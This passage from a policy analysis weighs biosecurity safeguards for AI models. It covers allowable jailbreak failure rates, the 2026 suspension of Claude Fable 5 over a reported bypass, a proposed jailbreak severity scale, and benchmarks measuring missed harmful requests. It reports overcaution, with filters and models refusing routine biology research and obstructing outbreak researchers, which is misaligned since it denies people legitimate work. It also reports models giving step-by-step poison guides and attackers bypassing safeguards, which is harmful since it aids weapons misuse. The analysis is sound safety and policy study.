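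If failures are independent, the attacker's chance of getting any one answer, q, must satisfy q^20 = 0.001, so q ≈ 0.71. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.71 then gives a failure rate per try, p, of about 2.4%. If one bypass serves all 20 questions, the attacker's chance of finding it in 50 tries must stay below 0.1%, which requires a p of about 0.002%. The same limit on attackers allows one failure in about 40 tries in the first case and one in 50,000 in the second.

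The threshold in deaths also matters much more in one case than in the other.

| Threshold T | Allowed failures per try, independent | Allowed failures per try, one bypass serves all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths a year | 2.4% | 0.0017% |
| 100 deaths a year | 3.0% | 0.017% |
| 1,000 deaths a year | 4.2% | 0.17% |

If failures are independent, accepting a hundred times as many deaths less than doubles the allowed failure rate, so people who disagree strongly about acceptable risk could still agree on a filter that misses 2% of requests. They could not agree if one bypass works for every question, because the allowed rate then rises in proportion to the number of deaths accepted.

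Johannes Heidecke's failure rate of "one in 100,000" may or may not be low enough, depending on the assumptions. If failures are independent, it would add practically no deaths. With a shared bypass and 50 tries per attacker, 0.05% of attackers would succeed, adding about six deaths a year, which meets even the strictest threshold in the table. If each attacker used all 1,000 of his tries to look for the bypass, about 1% would succeed, adding about 120 deaths a year. Nobody can judge a developer's acceptable failure rate without knowing what attackers need, how often they can try and whether failures are shared.

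A limit on the share of attackers who succeed can also be expressed as a limit on how long a jailbreak works. Suppose a universal jailbreak is public for part of the year, everyone who attacks during that period gets everything the safeguard is meant to block, and attacks are spread evenly over the year. The jailbreak could then work for about seven hours a year with a threshold of ten deaths, or about a month with a threshold of 1,000. Real attackers might wait for a leak, which would shorten the allowable time, but some would need more than seven hours to use one. Still, a promise to close a public jailbreak within hours is easier to check than a claimed failure rate of 0.0017%.

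### What developers and laws require

AI companies generally do not publish a value for T. Most have capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* compares these thresholds as of May 2025. Nearly all of them depend on whether the model gives a lot of help to people with little expertise, and each describes the amount of help with an adjective instead of a number.

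| Developer | Help that crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly assist" people with basic science backgrounds | What was online in 2023 |
| OpenAI ("High") | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Tools available in 2021 |
| Amazon | "material uplift" for non-experts | Other public research and tools |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly assist" someone with few resources | Not stated |

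The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so developers have to use their own judgement, which makes companies hard to compare. For example, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task but could not rule out a 2.6-fold one. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions from this trial about whether the help was significant without either breaking its own policy.

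If the baseline is fixed at a particular year, a company can't excuse each new model by saying the previous ones were nearly as helpful. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time, since an attacker in 2026 can use more than what was online in 2021.

OpenAI had a Critical level above High, for a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. Anthropic calls its present levels CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. It rewrote its policy in February 2026. In the new version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises to keep at least its existing level of protection for models that reach these thresholds, whatever competitors do. That protection includes classifiers, access controls and security against theft, but the promise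 doesn't limit how often these safeguards may fail.

Rewording a threshold can also move it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that CB-2 first concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Since May 2026, a model meets CB-2 only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new text is more specific. It also looks harder to meet, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing its best scientist. Two weeks after the change, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2 but said that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to meet the threshold under the old wording.

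Governments have mostly left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies that sign it to define their own risk tiers in terms of capabilities, explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. The companies agree not to go ahead if the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria.

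California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is one way this could happen. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which the state later amended, used 100 people and $1 billion. A risk threshold needs both a severity and a likelihood, but these laws give numbers only for the severity. They describe the likelihood with the words "material" in California's law and "unreasonable" in New York's bill. A one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is probably immaterial and a 10% chance is surely material, but the text gives developers little help with the cases in between.

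### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government may decide that a particular failure is unacceptable even without an agreed limit. The US government did so in June 2026, in a case about cybersecurity rather than biology. The case is the clearest recent example of officials acting on a very low tolerance for failure.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* reports that two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people might be able to get past the model's safeguards. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it. On Friday the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, and reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to take them down. Anthropic could not check users'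 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. Anthropic said that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. It later tested eight other models, including a much smaller one of its own, and reported that all of them could produce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

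Officials disagreed about both the bypass and the company's response to it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem, and accused the company of putting its product ahead of safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. A senior official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* attributes the controls partly to a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not mention this in their talks about the bypass.

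The public evidence about the bypass favours Anthropic. Thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* reports that Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, concluded that its findings "should never have triggered an export control". But she was judging one report, and officials had other reasons to worry. Anthropic could truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but on the day of the launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the head of red-teaming at the UK's AI Security Institute announced "substantial progress" towards one. His team had got harmful answers to single questions within hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps.

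The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes the commerce secretary's letter as saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic added the classifier that blocks nearly all uses of the reported technique.

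So officials accepted a model that might still fail occasionally against a technique they knew about, as long as Anthropic had responded. This fits a senior official's complaint, reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had damaged trust. Officials seem to have drawn the limit at reported bypasses that the company would not promptly fix.

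Such a rule is appealing in biology because many attackers could use the same unrepaired bypass. Its serious flaw as a general standard is that the number of reported bypasses depends heavily on how hard people look. A developer that paid skilled outsiders to attack its model would face more suspensions than one that discouraged testing, even if its own model were safer. The rule also needs a way to tell serious bypasses from trivial ones.

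### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic proposed such a scale when it brought the model back, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. As Anthropic explains it, assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
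- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill in using AI it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Assessors add up the scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example when no quick repair is possible, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0, however broad or well known it is.

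The four scores match quantities in the arithmetic above fairly well. Capability gain corresponds to the uplift that a failure gives one attacker, breadth to whether one bypass works for all of that attacker's questions, and the other two to how many attackers can use it. The scale adds its scores, whereas those quantities multiply, but adding points on an exponential scale is equivalent to multiplying. If each point stood for a threefold increase, a jailbreak with two more points for breadth and one more for discoverability would be 27 times as serious.

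The scale would not have ended the argument in June. On Anthropic's account, other models could do the same things, so the capability gain was zero and the bypass was at level 0. On Sacks's account, the bypass gave access to a cyberweapon and would have scored near the top. But the scale would have reduced the dispute to whether widely available models produce the same results, which someone could test. That would have been better than arguing over the word "serious". It would also have helped if someone other than the company under scrutiny had drafted the scoring rules or done the scoring.

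Biology would need a different version of this scoring. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw would have been severe in December 2021, when nobody else could find the flaw, but scores zero now that every scanner detects it. This is reasonable for software, where defenders can repair a flaw once it is public, but people do not become immune to a virus when instructions for making it become easier to find. It is also harder to test how much capability a jailbreak adds in biology. A cybersecurity expert can run code in minutes, while checking biological instructions could take weeks of work that nobody should do.

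Outsiders also have fewer ways to report what they find. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which lets anyone submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement. The article asks for a similar channel for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for other developers to do the same.

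### Whether to set a number at all

The suspension illustrates one of the better arguments for a numerical threshold, which is that people should choose it before they know which model it will affect. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company with a finished model has strong incentives to decide that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. A government in a dispute with a company may be tempted to decide that the risk is unacceptable. A number also lets people compare hazards. Without one, a company might spend heavily to prevent a biological risk of one death a year while tolerating a cyber risk of 100 deaths a year.

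Critics of numerical thresholds argue mainly that estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. Righetti's 90% interval for yearly deaths with AI ran from 1,200 to 305,000. Depending on where the true number lay in that range, a threshold of ten deaths a year would let safeguards fail for as many as one attacker in 120 or as few as one in 30,500. A requirement that vague could justify or rule out almost any safeguard now in use. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not setting a target in a 2024 post on safety cases. It wrote that a safety case should ideally put a limit on the probability of catastrophe, but that choosing the limit would depend on information it did not yet have.

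This is a good reason not to base the decision on the number alone, but a weaker reason to have no number, because a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes that level down. Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which companies use a risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because they are easier to test. For example, if testing suggests that safeguards fail for no more than 1% of attackers, and T is ten deaths a year, then under the formula the developer may release models with an R of up to 1,000. The developer would then ask experts which abilities would push R above 1,000. If a model had those abilities, the developer would need better safeguards or have to limit who can use it.

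"Safeguards may fail for 0.083% of attackers" sounds precise, but the denominator behind that figure is uncertain by a factor of about 250. It would be more honest to say "somewhere around one in 1,000, and possibly much less", and to require developers to show that their safeguards meet the limit even under a pessimistic estimate of R. Developers would then often need a stricter safeguard than the central estimate requires, or a delayed release, and would have to justify the added expense or delay.

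Rare, very large losses cause a different problem, which better estimates of the average would not solve. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of ten million deaths and a certainty of ten deaths both equal ten expected deaths a year, so both would meet the same threshold, though most people would not find them equally acceptable. Other industries deal with this by plotting the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a given number of people against that number, and drawing a line that the risk may not cross. A regulator could do the same for AI, with one limit for attacks that kill ten people and a far lower one for attacks that kill a million. The lower limit would be harder to verify, but it would stop a developer from using success in preventing minor attacks to offset a small chance of a pandemic.

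A threshold also gives its user a reason to produce a low estimate, much as Ron Fouchier had when he calculated his own laboratory's risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the risk into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and asking different outside assessors about each. An assessor who sees only one stage has less idea which answer would get the model released. But experts who share mistaken assumptions would still produce a biased total.

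If each developer sets its own T, the total risk can exceed what anyone has decided is acceptable, even if every developer is honest. If ten companies each accept ten expected deaths a year, the public faces 100. The total could grow further if each company counts only the risk that its model adds to what competitors' models already make possible. Once several companies have released similar models, each can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change little, so all of them can meet their thresholds while the total keeps rising. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit. A regulator could also set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies, as aviation authorities divided theirs among the possible faults of an aircraft.

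## What blocking costs biomedical work, and where to set the filter

A limit on expected deaths from misuse does not account for the harmless requests that a filter blocks. A developer could meet the strictest limit by refusing every question about biology, and the calculation would leave out any deaths caused by slower medical research. To decide where to set the filter, the developer has to measure the harm from misuse and the harm from blocking in the same units.

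### A rule for a single request

Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, B the benefit of answering a harmless request, and H the expected harm of answering a malicious one. On average, answering is worth

(1 − p)B − pH

and blocking is worth nothing. The developer should therefore block the request when this expression is negative, which is when

p > B/(B + H)

If H is a million times B, the cut-off is about one in a million.

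H is much smaller than the harm of an attack, because one answer rarely decides whether an attack succeeds. Suppose that answering a malicious request raises the chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in a million. H is then one expected death. If a regulator values a life at $10 million and a harmless answer saves a researcher $10 worth of time, H is a million times B. With these values, the developer should refuse someone who is 99.999% likely to be honest.

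In the misuse cases it disclosed in September 2026, Anthropic could not tell whether the research was legitimate. It erred on the side of caution because missing malicious activity could have severe consequences, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* adds that Anthropic keeps strict thresholds for dangerous biology requests even if they block some legitimate ones.

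The rule's weak point is H, because no trial has measured how much a single answer helps an attacker. If an answer adds only one in a billion to the chance of the same attack, the cut-off rises to about one in 1,000. Two people could therefore accept the rule and still disagree a thousandfold about the cut-off.

### Harmless blocks for each catch

Suppose one request in a million is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. Anthropic's classifiers flagged about 0.05% of ordinary traffic in December 2025. Out of every million requests, the filter blocks about 500 harmless ones and one malicious one, so anyone who looked through the blocked requests might conclude that the filter was broken.

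By the rule above, the filter is working well. A blocked request has about a one-in-500 chance of being malicious, which is 2,000 times the cut-off of one in a million. A request that passes has about a one-in-100-million chance, far below the cut-off. Blocking the 500 harmless requests does 500B of harm, while catching the malicious one prevents nearly a million B.

So a high ratio of harmless blocks to catches doesn't show that a filter is too strict. The developer needs to know whether tightening the filter slightly would prevent more harm than it causes. In the earlier invented example, the classifier's scores for harmless and dangerous requests follow overlapping bell curves. If one request in a million is malicious, the best setting depends on H as follows.

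| H as a multiple of B | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7% | 7% |
| 10 million | 23% | 1.2% |
| 100 million | 51% | 0.12% |
| 1 billion | 79% | 0.007% |

A filter setting that misses one dangerous request in 100,000 and blocks about 90% of harmless ones would be best if H were about four billion times B. Anyone who asks for near-perfection from a filter of a given quality is therefore also claiming that a harmless answer is worth very little.

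The best setting also depends on how common malicious requests are. If they are 100 times more common among virology questions than in general traffic, the filter should be set for virology as if H were 100 times larger. This is a good reason to filter some subjects much more strictly than others, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### The biology block on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Until then, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it made the change because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialised protein models at a prediction task in gene therapy, a skill that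 could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

The company reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covers all users, most of whom probably never ask about biology. If biologists accounted for 2% of sessions and the filter stopped every one, the average could still be under 5%. Outside testers saw higher rates. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, saw the model fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

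The block also caught basic questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users should now see far fewer fallbacks when interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and learning biology. The company says it blocked almost all biology on purpose and knew this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while the company refined the classifier. Biologists lost little compared with that delay, because they would have been using Opus 4.8 either way, but they were worse off than users in other fields, who could use the better model as soon as it returned from its June suspension.

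On 7 August Anthropic announced a new classifier. The company had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical tasks. Blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, a newer model.

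Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic gives captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of what such a block can affect. Scientists developed it after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a chemist doing similar work today would be asking about toxins.

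Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, describes smaller drawbacks of blocking. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model answers. It defends this by saying that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards and that biology is among the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest.

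That claim uses a narrow definition of a false positive. Anthropic counts a block as a mistake only if the request was outside the area it meant to block, and that area includes dual-use biology. The company can therefore count blocking an honest virologist's question as correct. Its false-positive rate could be close to zero even if professional virologists got almost no help from the model.

### The safety margin, and misses after the update

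In biology, Anthropic's safety margin covers requests that are very likely benign but come close to dual-use research. Anthropic blocks them because the classifier can make mistakes. The margin was very wide in June, and the August update narrowed it.

A developer can narrow the margin and reduce fallbacks by training a classifier that sorts requests better, or by moving the cut-off and accepting more misses. In the bell-curve example, a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests blocks 25% of harmless ones. The developer could cut those harmless blocks by 85%, to just under 4% of harmless requests, by moving the cut-off alone, but the filter would then miss 11% of dangerous requests. To get the same reduction while still missing only 1%, the developer would need a classifier that separates the averages of the two groups by 4.1 standard deviations rather than 3.

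So the 85% figure doesn't show whether misses increased, or by how much. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate for either the old classifier or the new one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the change as a loosening of the biology safeguards on a public model.

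Much of the improvement probably came from better sorting. Questions about symptoms and blood tests have little to do with weapons, and a classifier that recognises them can let them through at little risk. But a company that announces how many harmless requests it has stopped blocking should also publish its miss rates before and after the change, measured on the same set of dangerous requests. Without both rates, outsiders can't tell whether the filter improved or just became more lenient.

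### Tests that measure both errors

Two groups published tests in July 2026 that each measure both misses and over-blocking. SecureBio's test, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), has 542 questions written by 15 specialists with PhDs. Models should refuse 398 of them when a member of the public asks. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous subjects and 149 dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to discuss. Models should answer the remaining 144, many of which deal with harmless aspects of alarming subjects. The researchers put each question ten times to each of 52 models, and three small language models judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal.

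The models correctly refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous requests. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but those that refused the largest share of dangerous requests tended to answer the fewest harmless ones.

| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
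| GPT-5 | 73.4% | about 98% or more |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 more of every 100 dangerous requests than GPT-5 did, and 22 to 24 more of every 100 harmless ones. If one request in a million is malicious, a developer should prefer Sonnet's behaviour only if H is more than about a million times B. Sonnet's extra refusals probably block less legitimate work than this suggests, because the harmless questions it refused were mostly borderline, and borderline questions are more common in the test than in ordinary use.

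Some developers can block more dangerous requests with almost no effect on honest users. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the dangerous requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its handling of harmless ones changed by no more than about two percentage points. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes from such cases that a model can become safer without refusing more harmless questions. This holds for models with weak safeguards, but the strictest models do seem to face a trade-off between blocking dangerous requests and answering harmless ones.

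Over the same weeks, GPT-5.5 fell from 67% to 52% and Grok 4.20 from 80% to 68%, so a score describes a model only on the day of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) later reported that the Beam model refused 64.6% of the dangerous requests, placing second among 13 models.

BioTIER does not measure how useful a model's answers would be to an attacker, and it leaves out jailbreaks and long conversations. Marshall and colleagues therefore treat the share of dangerous questions a model answers as an upper limit on the information it gives away.

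In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks, most of which came with data files to analyse. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and invented 46 others that resemble research but conceal a hazard. They ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent.

The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every system refused routine work more often than hazardous work. If a system refuses 74% of routine tasks and 62% of hazardous ones, its refusals don't help separate attackers from scientists, because a refused task is slightly less likely to be hazardous than one picked at random.

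The companies' filters caused most of the refusals, before the model began reasoning about the task. GPT-5.5's filter stopped 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91 across the 16 systems). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters react to alarming words instead of analysing the biology. When they asked the agents to judge whether a task was safe instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok recognised 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% when asked to do the task. This is weak evidence that reasoning helps, because the gain is small and few runs got past the filters.

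Wintermute and colleagues designed the test to be difficult for filters. They chose routine tasks that often contain alarming words and wrote hazardous tasks that avoid them. Filters can fail badly on such tasks, both by blocking routine ones and by allowing hazardous ones, but the test doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

SecureBio calls over-refusal a minority problem, while Wintermute and colleagues find that many systems refuse legitimate research at high rates. Both can be right, because they classify dual-use research differently. A refusal to discuss a published method for engineering viruses with an unverified user could score as a success on BioTIER and as an over-refusal on BioSecBench-Refusal. Wintermute and colleagues accept that a developer may reasonably refuse some of the routine tasks in their test, and that the right level of strictness depends on who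 uses the system. The tests differ mainly on professional research, which Fable 5 still blocks, rather than on schoolwork or weapons.

### Weaker models and less detailed answers

Instead of refusing a request, a developer can use a fallback, which answers it with a weaker model. This changes both sides of the decision rule. Suppose the weaker model provides 80% of the benefit to an honest user and 20% of the harm from a malicious one. Sending a harmless request to it then loses 0.2B of benefit, and sending a malicious one prevents 0.8H of harm. If H is a million times B, the cut-off falls from one in a million to one in four million, so a developer can justify sending more requests to a fallback than it could justify refusing.

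Passing blocked requests to a weaker model works only if that model is much less useful for weapons than for medicine. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less dangerous in biology than Fable 5, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 therefore answers biology questions itself instead of passing them on. But a model almost as good as Fable 5 for vaccine work would probably be almost as good for an attacker. The weaker model can also refuse the request. Opus 4.8, which received the blocked requests in June, refused about 95% of BioTIER's dangerous questions, including many about dual-use research.

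Another option is to limit the detail in the answer. OpenAI calls this safe completion, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how the company trained GPT-5 to do it. Earlier models learned to judge the request and either comply or refuse. This made them sensitive to wording, and OpenAI's o3 model fully answered one version of a question about fireworks but refused another that asked for the same information. The newer training judges the answer instead. For each answer, one grader scores helpfulness, h, and another scores safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is

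r = h × s

A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving a reward of 0.1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 0.9 and 0.1, giving 0.09. A general explanation that leaves out the practical steps might score 0.5 and 1, giving 0.5, so training favors it. A polite refusal can also score well if it suggests safer alternatives, which count towards helpfulness.

Yuan and colleagues tested models on 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of which only looked dangerous. Of two models that differed only in their safety training, the one trained on safe completion was about as safe as the one trained to refuse, and its safe answers scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

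The comparison between the two matched models is the better evidence for the method, since GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. It suggests that limiting detail can help honest users without making answers less safe. The drop from 42.7% to 14.7% suggests that counting misses alone can mislead, because a miss that reveals a general principle matters less than one that reveals a working procedure. However, a language model did the grading, and the prompts did not come from attackers who adapted to the answers.

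The reward formula also seems to penalise the worst dangers too little. An answer with full helpfulness and a safety score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8, more than the 0.5 for the completely safe explanation. If H is a million times B, even a small leak should outweigh any gain in helpfulness. OpenAI gives severe violations a safety score of zero, which removes much of this problem as long as the grader detects them.

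Safe completion helps students and patients more than specialists. A general explanation of how a vaccine works may be all a student needs, but a virologist already knows it and is asking for the detail that the model was trained to leave out. BioTIER counts an answer that gives only general background as a refusal, and the virologist would probably see it that way too.

### Deaths from delay

The strongest objection to strict filters is that people also die when cures are delayed. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for the company's protein experts, and that the work produced strong candidates for nine of 14 protein targets. These are the company's claims about its own product, and a candidate still needs years of testing before it can treat anyone. But if the claims are even partly right, researchers without access to such a model are losing time.

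Suppose a new medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, and blocked requests delay it by a month. About 830 people would die because of the delay. Luca Righetti's central estimate is that future AI without safeguards would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, so safeguards that removed nine-tenths of the risk would prevent 10,800. Blocking would have to delay 13 such medicines by a month every year to cause as many deaths. If the true risk were a tenth of Righetti's estimate, delaying one or two a year would be enough. Both sides of this comparison are guesses, and nobody has measured how much filters delay research.

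The evidence of harm so far is a handful of cases. Digital Trends, summarising the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The summary doesn't specify how long the interference lasted or whether it affected any patients. A scientist working on a Lassa fever vaccine also ran into a model's restrictions. These reports show that filters can obstruct the people they are supposed to protect, but not how often.

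According to the same investigation, OpenAI's executives were reluctant to make their models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the models. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that they told staff the models should not say "no" too often. It also reports that some users who asked about poisons and biological weapons received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. A lenient filter also carries risks, which would be much easier to see after an attack.

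This difference in visibility could distort a company's decisions. People could trace an attack to a particular conversation and blame the company, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a drug had arrived a month earlier. A company that worried mainly about blame would therefore block too much. Commercial pressure works in the opposite direction, because biologists who keep getting refusals may switch to another provider. It isn't obvious which pressure is stronger, and the answer probably varies between companies.

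B should count only what blocked researchers lose by not having the best model, because they can still use a weaker model, specialised software, colleagues or the published literature. People who defend strict filters rightly point this out, but the same reasoning applies to H, because attackers have other tools too. If the alternatives halve both B and H, the cut-off stays where it was.

When one company's model blocks a question, the alternatives may not help researchers and attackers equally. A researcher at a public agency may be allowed to use only approved software, whereas an attacker can use anything he can find. On BioTIER's 398 dangerous questions, the most permissive model answered 379, and at least one of six models answered 388. If the researcher is restricted to approved software, blocking by one company reduces the attacker's options less than the researcher's, which supports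 a more lenient filter. This argument is weaker where the best closed model is far ahead of the others, but SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by only about four months.

A broad block can also send work to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, researchers were using an outside platform that automatically passed rejected prompts to another AI model. The company that blocks such a request also can't see what the user does next. If honest scientists move in large numbers, developers of less guarded models gain customers and income, and have less reason to add safeguards. One case can't show how common this is, but a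 developer overstates what its filter does if it counts every blocked request as harm prevented.

Under the decision rule, a single setting will serve some users badly. An ordinary harmless answer was worth $10 in the example, but an answer to an outbreak investigator might save a life. B would then equal H, and the developer should answer unless the sender is more likely than not to be malicious. That cut-off is 500,000 times higher than the one for an ordinary user. A filter that checks only the text cannot safely apply the higher cut-off, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating an outbreak.

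## Access for verified researchers

An attacker can easily claim to be investigating an outbreak, but getting a public-health agency to confirm the claim is much harder. A developer that checks who its users are can apply a looser filter to those it has checked. This can reduce both misses and false positives, which moving a single cut-off for everyone cannot do.

Vetting works by changing p, the probability that a request is malicious, as estimated before anyone reads it. Suppose one virology request in 10,000 is malicious, and the harm from answering it, H, is again a million times the benefit of answering a harmless one, B. With the bell-curve classifier from the earlier examples, the best single filter blocks 51% of harmless requests and misses 0.12% of malicious ones.

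Suppose the developer vets its users, and 90% of the harmless virology requests but only 1% of the malicious ones come from people who pass. About one request in 900,000 from people who pass is then malicious, compared with about one in 1,000 from everyone else. Applying the cut-off rule to each group separately gives these results.

| | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
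| One filter for everybody | 51% | 0.12% |
| Vetted users | 7% | 6% |
| Everyone else | 79% | 0.007% |
| Both groups together | 14% | 0.07% |

The filter for vetted users misses 6% of dangerous requests, but few dangerous requests reach it. Honest scientists outside the programme are worse off than before because the developer has more reason to suspect them.

The weak point is the assumption that vetted accounts send 1% of malicious requests, a share no developer can observe. If they sent 10% while the developer still assumed 1%, the overall miss rate would be 0.63%, five times the rate without vetting. If the share were above about 8%, the harm from the extra misses would outweigh the benefit of the unblocked research. A badly run programme can therefore be worse than none, and the outcome depends heavily on what developers check.

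### What the programmes offer in late 2026

Anthropic built its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Participants get Claude Mythos 5.1, which can answer many of the research questions that the public Fable 5.1 still passes to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards for participants are designed for professional research and development, and all other safeguards stay on. In June, the company planned to give selected researchers a model with no biology or chemistry safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The program that opened therefore appears to be stricter than the one first planned.

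At first, only US organisations could take part, and R&D World described the programme as invitation-only. By November, life scientists could apply for access to a newer model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model as available to vetted organisations.

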